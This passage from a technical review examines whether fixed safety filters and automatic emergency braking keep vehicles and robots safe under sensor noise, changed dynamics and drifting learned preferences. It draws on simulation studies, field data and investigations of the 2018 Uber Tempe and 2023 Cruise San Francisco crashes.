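The plain filter treated the estimate as exact. In the pursuit task it hardly reduced collisions, because the pursuer was usually too close by the time the filter acted. A fixed margin prevented most collisions in every task, so designers could get much of the new method's benefit without using it.

The belief barrier did worse than expected from its formula. In the car simulation, new measurements pushed it below zero in 78% of runs even while the filter could still find a command. The filter found no command in 13% of steps, because the car was heading straight for the obstacle's centre and a small turn did not immediately change its distance from the obstacle.

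The estimation-aware filter intervened in almost every pursuit. Its unsafe set covered 14 to 37 times the area of the plain filter's, partly because Paudel and Borquez deliberately made the sensor noise large. They also started every run just outside this set, where their filter should be able to succeed. But in the car simulation it intervened on no more steps than the typical fixed margin, and in the quadrotor simulation its total correction was the smallest of any filter, which is possible because early corrections can be gentle.

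The car simulation is directly relevant to reward drift because the accuracy of the car's estimate depends on where it drives. Paudel and Borquez's filter already includes the relation between distance and noise, so it should adjust to a shift caused by the controller if that relation is correct. They did not test it with a changed objective.

Their theorem guarantees that, at any moment when the filter certifies the belief as safe, the true state is safe with a probability of at least 98.9%. It does not limit the risk over a whole run, and it assumes that errors are normally distributed and that the estimator gives their size correctly. The safe set comes from a neural network. When the researchers compared part of it with a more exact calculation, they found that the network had marked 4 to 9% of the unsafe set as safe.

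### The same filter behind different controllers

Vahs and colleagues' tests come closer to changing the objective while the constraint stays fixed and the sensors are noisy. Their full system combines a controller that drives the robot toward the goal, a learned controller that steers it toward informative measurements, and the belief filter. They tested these parts separately and together.

In Lightdark, a robot on a line must find its position before it stops at the goal, and it gets the best measurements right next to the forbidden area. In Antenna, a robot on a plane measures only its distance from an antenna. Each figure in the table is a percentage of 100 runs. CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW are tree-search planners for constrained POMDPs, and the table gives their results with a planning step of 0.1 seconds.

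| Controller | Lightdark: reached goal | Lightdark: stayed safe | Lightdark: both | Antenna: reached goal | Antenna: stayed safe | Antenna: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW | 52 | 86 | 47 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| CPFT-DPW | 66 | 79 | 56 | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| goal only | 51 | 100 | 51 | 53 | 37 | 33 |
| goal and filter | 51 | 100 | 51 | 5 | 98 | 5 |
| goal and information | 100 | 3 | 3 | 97 | 41 | 40 |
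| all three | 99 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 98 | 95 |

In Lightdark, adding the search for information to an unfiltered controller cut the share of safe runs from 100% to 3%, because the information was next to the danger. With the filter, adding the search did not affect safety. In Antenna, the filter also kept 98% of runs safe with either controller, and adding the search raised the share that also reached the goal from 5% to 95%.

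The comparison with the constrained planners is less conclusive. Vahs and colleagues gave them a reward based on distance to the goal and a cost based on distance to the unsafe area, with settings from an earlier study, so the planners solved a different problem from the one they were scored on. A one-second planning step let them look further ahead but reduced their success rates in Lightdark to 40% and 35%. The result is good evidence that a single search struggles to both react quickly and plan far ahead, but weaker evidence that limits on expected cost are the wrong tool.

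In another task, the choice of controller did affect safety, even with the filter. The robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls, and the filter accepted a 10% risk per interval because the robot would not have moved at a lower risk. When the controller had to gather information quickly, 97% of runs were safe. When Vahs and colleagues relaxed this requirement, the robot took shorter paths to the goal, but only 87 to 91% of runs were safe in the four most relaxed settings. They attribute the drop in safety to poorer information gathering.

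The filter's rules were the same in all these runs, but the controller determined how often the accepted risk arose, as with the probabilistic shields. A learned reward that undervalues information could therefore make a car less safe even if the reward doesn't favor short gaps.

The filter could also leave the robot stuck. In one run the belief split into two groups of particles, and the direct route to the goal would have taken one group through the forbidden area, so the robot stayed where it was. Vahs and colleagues freed it by adding a rule that sends the robot to gather information if it has learned nothing for one second, though they do not claim the rule works in every case.

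### When the brakes or the road change

A filter can fail even with perfect sensors if the car responds differently from the filter's model. Suppose a load makes the car 50% heavier, so the same braking force decelerates it at 0.4 m/s² instead of 0.6. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, a filter that still assumes the old weight starts full braking when the gap is 22.8 m. The car now needs 31.3 m to match speeds, so it hits the car ahead at a relative speed of 2.6 m/s.

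Slippery roads and worn brakes have the same effect. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) notes that limiting a system's acceleration may make it impossible to satisfy barrier conditions that it could satisfy with unlimited power. A limit tighter than the designers assumed can also make these conditions impossible to satisfy. A designer could always assume the worst brakes, but this makes every gap longer.

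Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, try to detect the change instead. Before deployment, they train a set of neural networks that each describe one possible pattern of motion. While the robot runs, the software finds the weighted combination of these patterns that best fits its recent movements. For a car, those movements would include how much it slowed after each braking command. The weights stand in for friction, mass and other properties that the robot can't measure.

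If the robot is well clear of danger, the shield lets the policy act freely. Otherwise it works in four steps.

1. It draws several candidate actions from the policy.
2. It predicts the next state for each one, using the current weights.
3. It subtracts a margin for recent prediction errors from the predicted safety value, such as the distance to an obstacle.
4. It picks at random among the candidates with the highest positive scores, or takes the highest-scoring candidate if none is positive.

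The constraint is still fixed in the sense used here, because the definition of a forbidden state does not change. But the actions it permits now depend on what the software learns. If the software overestimates how well the brakes work, it permits a shorter gap, as if someone had relaxed the rule. Designers could prevent this by letting the adaptation lengthen the calculated distance but never shorten it below a value they have tested.

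This shield also depends on the learned reward in a way that a filter free to choose any command does not. All its candidates come from the policy. If the reward has drifted until the policy almost never proposes hard braking, hard braking may not be among them, and the shield then takes the least dangerous of several bad options. Kwon and colleagues' theorem reflects this. It limits the long-run share of steps with a violation to

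δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is the chosen rate of prediction failures and ε, between 0 and 1, depends on how often the shield can select a safe action. If it always can, ε is 0. If it never can, ε is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. In the experiments δ was 2%, which would allow 72 violating steps an hour in a car that acts once a second.

A drifted reward could also reduce the data on how the car brakes. A car that has only braked gently has little data on its grip in an emergency stop, so its prediction would be least reliable in an emergency.

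Kwon and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots with four tasks each. They varied gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia during training, then tested the policies with more extreme values and more obstacles. They also added a safety term to the training objective to discourage unsafe actions. Combining this term with the shield gave the best balance of safety and performance. The shield alone reduced violations compared with other methods, but less consistently. The full benefit therefore requires keeping the safety term whenever someone retrains the reward.

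The shield ran its full check on 7 to 29% of steps and increased the computing time per episode by 5 to 45%. Kwon and colleagues warn that the guarantee could create false confidence if the networks' training data do not cover extreme conditions. They ran all their tests in simulation.

### Trials on real robots

Rober and colleagues tested their learned filter on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, which had to walk past two obstacles. The robot estimated its position from its own movements and underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. They also added a sideways error of 15 cm. They ran ten trials with an ordinary barrier filter and ten with the learned one, from a range of starting positions.

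The robot entered the forbidden zone around an obstacle in three of the ten trials with the ordinary filter and in none with the learned one. If the two filters were equally reliable, all three collisions would fall in the ordinary filter's trials by chance about one time in ten. The recorded paths are stronger evidence than the count. In a collision with the first obstacle, the sideways error had put the robot's estimated position on the wrong side of the obstacle. In a collision with the second, the robot was much further along its path than estimated.

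Zero collisions in ten trials is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%. The researchers set the filter's error bound to cover both the robot's typical error, which they had measured beforehand, and the error they added. The trials therefore show that the filter handles errors of the expected size, but not whether it handles larger ones.

Real robots can also cross the edge of the calculated safe set. Derajić's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, describes a filter for robots that move among people. Its barrier value is the distance to a person minus a learned correction for how the robot and the person can move. The correction is never negative, so a learning error cannot make the filter classify a collision as safe, but the error can still make the filter act too late.

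On a delivery robot with its own cameras and laser scanner, the barrier value became slightly negative as the robot passed a pedestrian, so the safety guarantee briefly lapsed. Derajić attributes this to measurement noise and differences between the model and the real robot. The robot did not touch the pedestrian, because the required distance included a physical buffer and the filter soon restored a positive value.

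The barrier value also dipped below zero in a trial where a small quadrotor flew among five others, although its distance to them stayed positive. With two conventional filters, the quadrotor collided. The trial covered a single scenario with accurate positions for all the aircraft, and Derajić calls it a demonstration rather than a statistical comparison.

Similar dips occurred in *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), where a quadrotor flew down a cluttered hallway. Its combined barrier value fell slightly below zero, but every original distance constraint still held. The researchers expect such small violations in any real system. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the barrier values stayed positive in three flights among nine obstacles, but the lowest value corresponded to a distance of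 only about 5.5 cm.

Adding a buffer in metres to any calculated margin is therefore sensible. But if a drifted reward kept a car at the edge of the safe set, the car would rely on the buffer far more often than in these short trials.

The trials show that the calculations run fast enough on real machines. Vahs and colleagues ran their filter 50 times a second with 8,000 particles on a floating robot that found its position by bumping into walls. Trials can also reveal errors that a simulation left out. These trials are far too few to establish a failure rate, since three successful flights are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%. The researchers knew the obstacles or could track them accurately in most trials, and they never changed a learned preference.

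### What the extra caution costs

The measured losses in performance from robust filters range from almost none to nearly total. Critics argue that allowing for every error makes a robot too slow to be useful. At the higher noise setting in Rober and colleagues' quadrotor simulation, flights took 1.3% longer with the learned filter than with the ordinary barrier, while collisions fell from 17.7% to zero. Derajić's simulated delivery robot reached its goal safely in about 82% of runs among 15 pedestrians, compared with 64% for the best alternative, and path lengths and travel times were similar.

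In Vahs and colleagues' Antenna task, by contrast, adding the filter to the goal controller cut the share of successful runs from 33% to 5%. The robot's position estimate was too uncertain for it to pass the forbidden area, and the goal controller did nothing to reduce that uncertainty. Most of the loss disappeared when another controller gathered information, so the filter's strictness was not the only cause.

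A car following another in its lane can't steer aside to allow for uncertainty, so it mainly has to keep a longer gap. In the earlier example of the RSS formula, two cars at 30 m/s needed a gap of 79 m, and a lane could carry about 1,280 cars an hour. Adding 1.5 m to the gap for position error reduces that number by about 2%. Also allowing for an error of 1 m/s in the front car's speed brings the reduction to about 6%.

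Allowing for weak brakes reduces traffic much more. Assuming that the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4 increases the gap to 119 m and cuts the lane's flow by a third, to about 870 cars an hour. Designers who always assumed such brakes would require this gap even on dry roads. An adaptive filter would require it only when grip is poor, but it has to detect the change before the car needs the longer distance.

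## Records from vehicles and robots in use

Of the systems on the road, ordinary adaptive cruise control is the most similar to a controller with a learned preference and a fixed minimum distance. The driver chooses from a few following distances, and the manufacturer sets the shortest. Pressing the button for a shorter gap changes the preference but not the limit. *Car-Following Properties of a Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control System*, which describes a field test of two identical cars in the Netherlands, notes that manufacturers rarely publish how these systems work.

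### The gaps drivers choose

In *A Field Operational Test of Adaptive Cruise Control System Operability*, Fancher, Ervin and Bogard (1998) compared manual driving with adaptive cruise control in everyday use and found longer following distances with the system on. Part of the difference may arise because drivers use the system more in light traffic, which also allows longer gaps.

Fancher and colleagues' result is compatible with Louw and colleagues' simulator study, in which drivers followed more closely after a spell of automated driving, because Fancher and colleagues measured the gap while the system was still working. If both effects are real, a controller that learns from manual driving could learn shorter and shorter gaps from a driver whose cruise control has always kept a long one.

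The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Study on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023) found that nearly 80% of drivers in Virginia and Washington, D.C., were consistently comfortable with the gap their cruise control kept at nine speeds between 25 and 65 mph (40 to 105 km/h). That figure alone does not show how many of the other drivers wanted a longer gap and how many wanted a shorter one. Only drivers who wanted a shorter gap would push a learned gap towards the factory minimum.

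The shortest setting limits only the gap the controller aims for, as do the clamped time gaps in Zhao and colleagues' system. If the car ahead brakes hard, the follower may need to brake harder than cruise control generally does. The driver or automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it detects an impending collision, then has to prevent the crash.

### How many crashes automatic braking prevents

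Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is useful evidence because it backs up a human driver, a controller whose preferences change all the time. It applies the same rule whether the driver got too close out of habit, impatience or inattention.

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), pool their data. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states and identified 7.7 million vehicles that had been in a crash.

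Police reports don't record how far each car had driven. PARTS's main method, quasi-induced exposure, therefore counts crashes that the feature should not affect and uses them as a stand-in for time on the road. In its simplest form the calculation is

effectiveness = 1 − (relevant / control crashes, with AEB) / (relevant / control crashes, without AEB)

If cars without AEB struck the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 control crashes, and cars with AEB did so 51 times, AEB's effectiveness would be 49%. PARTS also adjusted for differences in drivers, vehicles and conditions.

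The actual reduction was 49%, rising from 46% for cars of model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for model years 2021 to 2023. A follow-up on injuries, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found a 55.3% reduction for crashes with moderate or worse injuries.

PARTS had data on whether each car was built with AEB, but not on whether the system was on at the time of the crash, so the figure may understate the effect of a working system. If 10% of drivers had switched AEB off, a 49% reduction overall would mean a reduction of about 54% for the rest. But every car with AEB also had a forward collision warning, and some of the benefit must come from drivers who braked when they heard it. The estimate also includes any change in how people drive once they have AEB.

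A drifted reward could cancel the large benefit of halving rear-end crashes. If the reward doubled the number of crashes that would happen without AEB, and AEB still prevented 49% of them, the car would crash slightly more often than a car with the original reward and no AEB (0.51 × 2 = 1.02). AEB might also prevent less than 49% of crashes, because shorter gaps leave less room to brake.

A safety layer that only warns the driver seems to prevent fewer crashes than one that also intervenes. PARTS found no significant reduction in single-vehicle road-departure crashes among cars with only a lane-departure warning. Cars that could also steer themselves back into their lane had about 5% fewer of these crashes.

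### Pedestrians the software does not detect

The evidence for pedestrians is weaker. PARTS measured a reduction of 8.5% in frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, a group that includes cyclists and people on scooters. A drifted reward would cancel that benefit if it increased the number of dangerous encounters by only 9%. The reduction was 10% for crashes with fatal or serious injuries, but there were too few of these to show whether the effect varies with severity.

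The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, had earlier found a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, a figure repeated in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). The PARTS result may differ partly because PARTS included cyclists and counted only certain single-vehicle crashes. The earlier IIHS research found no benefit on unlit roads at night, where a pedestrian's risk of dying is highest.

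In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested how street lighting and a pedestrian's clothing affect automatic emergency braking in three cars. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult mannequin crossed in front of it. The table gives the average speed reduction before the car reached the mannequin in the tests without street lighting.

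| Mannequin's clothing | Headlights | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| black | low beams | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| black with reflective jacket | low beams | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| black with reflective strips | low beams | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The strips on the limbs and joints help human drivers recognise a walking person. The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for a mannequin wearing them, even under street lights. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected separate segments instead of a human form. They add that the standard test mannequin may encourage companies to design for it. In that case, the test itself would have helped create a deployment shift.

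A larger safety margin would not have prevented these collisions. The allowances for position error in the previous section all start from an estimate of the obstacle's position, and software that has not detected a pedestrian has no such estimate.

Cars hit the mannequin in 59% of the 167 trials, but Kidd and Spivey chose difficult conditions, so this is not an estimate of the collision rate on real roads. Although they ran at most three trials per car for each combination of clothing, lighting and crossing direction, the differences between cars are too large to be due to chance. The Mazda hit the mannequin in 88% of its trials and the Honda in 84%, but the Subaru hit it in only 2%, so a 2023 car could pass these tests.

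Other tests suggest rapid improvement. In night-time tests by the motoring organisation AAA, cars avoided none of the pedestrian collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025, according to the AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. High-visibility clothing had mixed effects in these tests too, ranging from better avoidance to complete failure to detect the pedestrian.

### The US standard for automatic braking

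Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 will require all new light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking that avoids hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and detects pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA issued the standard in 2024 and made small corrections that November, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

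Large manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with FMVSS 127, the automatic emergency braking standard. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the deadline to 1 September 2031, in a press release titled *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, the extension is not yet final, and the public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. Earlier in 2026, the law firm Nelson Mullins wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that a court challenge to the standard was on hold and that the 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

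NHTSA attributes the delay to preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency has also asked for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and said it would put road users at further risk.

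Nearly all new cars already have AEB because 20 manufacturers promised in 2016 to install it. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now met the last target. The promise set a much lower bar than the standard does. A car can satisfy it by slowing by 10 mph in a 25 mph test, which means it still hits the obstacle at 15 mph (24 km/h). Many current models do far better, but a designer who relies on AEB as a fixed layer behind a learned reward needs to know how much the car's system can slow it.

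### Tempe, 2018

Individual failures of automated cars provide more detail than crash statistics because the cars record what their software calculated. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table lists the main changes in how the software classified her.

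| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
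| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was moving across the road. It treated anything classed as "other" as stationary, and it expected a vehicle or bicycle to travel along its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design did not account for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The true state was missing from the belief support, so a shield that checked every state in the support would not have helped.

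The brakes were adequate. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) stops in 42 m, so braking had to begin at least 2.1 seconds before impact. The radar had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, which left 3.5 seconds to predict her path.

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent the collision within its braking limits. It then suppressed emergency braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the human operator time to take over, although the software did not alert her during that second.

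After the pause, the design allowed maximum braking only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking could have made the collision less severe. Uber later changed this.

Removing the pause alone would not have prevented the collision, because the car had only about 22 m left. Braking at once within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to between 49 and 56 km/h, depending on how much the car was already slowing for its next turn. Braking immediately at the full 7 m/s² would have reduced it to about 28 km/h. The car had already lost most of its opportunity to slow down because its earlier predictions were wrong.

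The car also had a second fixed layer, the automatic emergency braking (AEB) installed by its manufacturer, Volvo. Uber had disabled it whenever its own system was driving, because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its AEB would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, by delaying the car long enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the impact speed was below 10 mph (16 km/h). These results are a best case because the simulation assumed ideal sensors. After the crash, Uber left Volvo's system on.

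Volvo's system was designed for a limited range of speeds, and a learned preference could take a car above that range. The system could prevent a collision with another vehicle if the difference in speed was at most 31 mph (50 km/h). Above that, it could only soften the impact. If a driver's learned speed rises from 90 to 110 km/h and the car comes up behind traffic moving at 50 km/h, the difference rises from 40 to 60 km/h. The brakes would still work as designed, but they could only soften a collision that they could have prevented at the lower speed. For pedestrians, the system was meant to brake at speeds up to 43 mph (69 km/h), and the test car in Tempe approached at slightly more than that, about 72 km/h.

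The operator, who was the last safeguard, was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads that night. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A stuck shield that hands over to a person also depends on that person paying attention, and the NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation.

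### San Francisco, 2023

The car in the Tempe crash braked too late, but a driverless taxi in San Francisco caused further harm by moving again after it had hit a pedestrian and stopped. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the taxi, which was run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise described the taxi's own collision with her as unavoidable.

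Fortune (2024) reported that the taxi stopped after detecting her, but its software classified the collision as a side impact and the taxi began to pull over while she was pinned underneath. It dragged her about 6 m. She survived with severe injuries. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent, the engineering firm General Motors hired to investigate, found that the software failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Together these errors led the car to carry on instead of making an emergency stop.

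Pulling over was the wrong response here, though it is reasonable after a minor side collision because it takes the car out of traffic. A minimum-gap rule would not have covered this situation either, because the gap was already zero.

A shield based on the belief support, which allows only actions that are safe in every state the software considers possible, might have done better. After the collision, either the car had been hit from the side or someone might be underneath it. Staying still would not have injured the woman further in either case, but pulling over was acceptable only in the first. The shield would have kept the car still until the software had ruled out a person underneath. If the three errors had made the software rule that out wrongly, the shield would have failed too. Stopping in a traffic lane has its own risks, so designers would also need a way for a person to check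 the scene quickly.

### Why crash records reveal so little about drift

These two crashes are good evidence that safety rules fail when the software misjudges what is around the car. Published accounts trace both to perception, prediction and fallback design. The crashes provide little evidence about reward drift, because neither involved a personal reward learned from a passenger and the same errors could have occurred with a perfectly accurate reward.

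Reports of individual crashes also omit the trips on which nothing went wrong. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, according to the NTSB. In 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, and in eight another vehicle sideswiped it. The test cars may have been hit from behind because they braked cautiously or abruptly to keep their distance from what was ahead, but cars waiting at traffic lights get hit from behind too. Determining whether braking was the cause would require the circumstances of each crash, the distance the fleet drove and a comparable rate for human drivers.

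Companies also control much of the information that investigators receive. Cruise initially told some regulators that the taxi had stopped but not that it had dragged the woman, according to documents Bloomberg reviewed. The company later admitted giving NHTSA a false record and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

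To detect drift, a study would have to follow ordinary trips as well as crashes. It would record the gap each driver wanted, the gap the car kept and every intervention by the driver or the automatic brakes, before and after each update to the reward. Comparing interventions per hour at the same gap and speed would distinguish a change in the gaps and speeds at which the car drives from a change in how well its safety layer works under those conditions.

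In an NHTSA field test, ordinary drivers in southeastern Michigan used 11 cars with adaptive cruise control and a forward crash warning over 12 months. The design could be adapted to study a fixed safety distance. A fleet of that size can provide many hours of data on following distances, but would have far too few crashes to measure how often a fixed distance fails.
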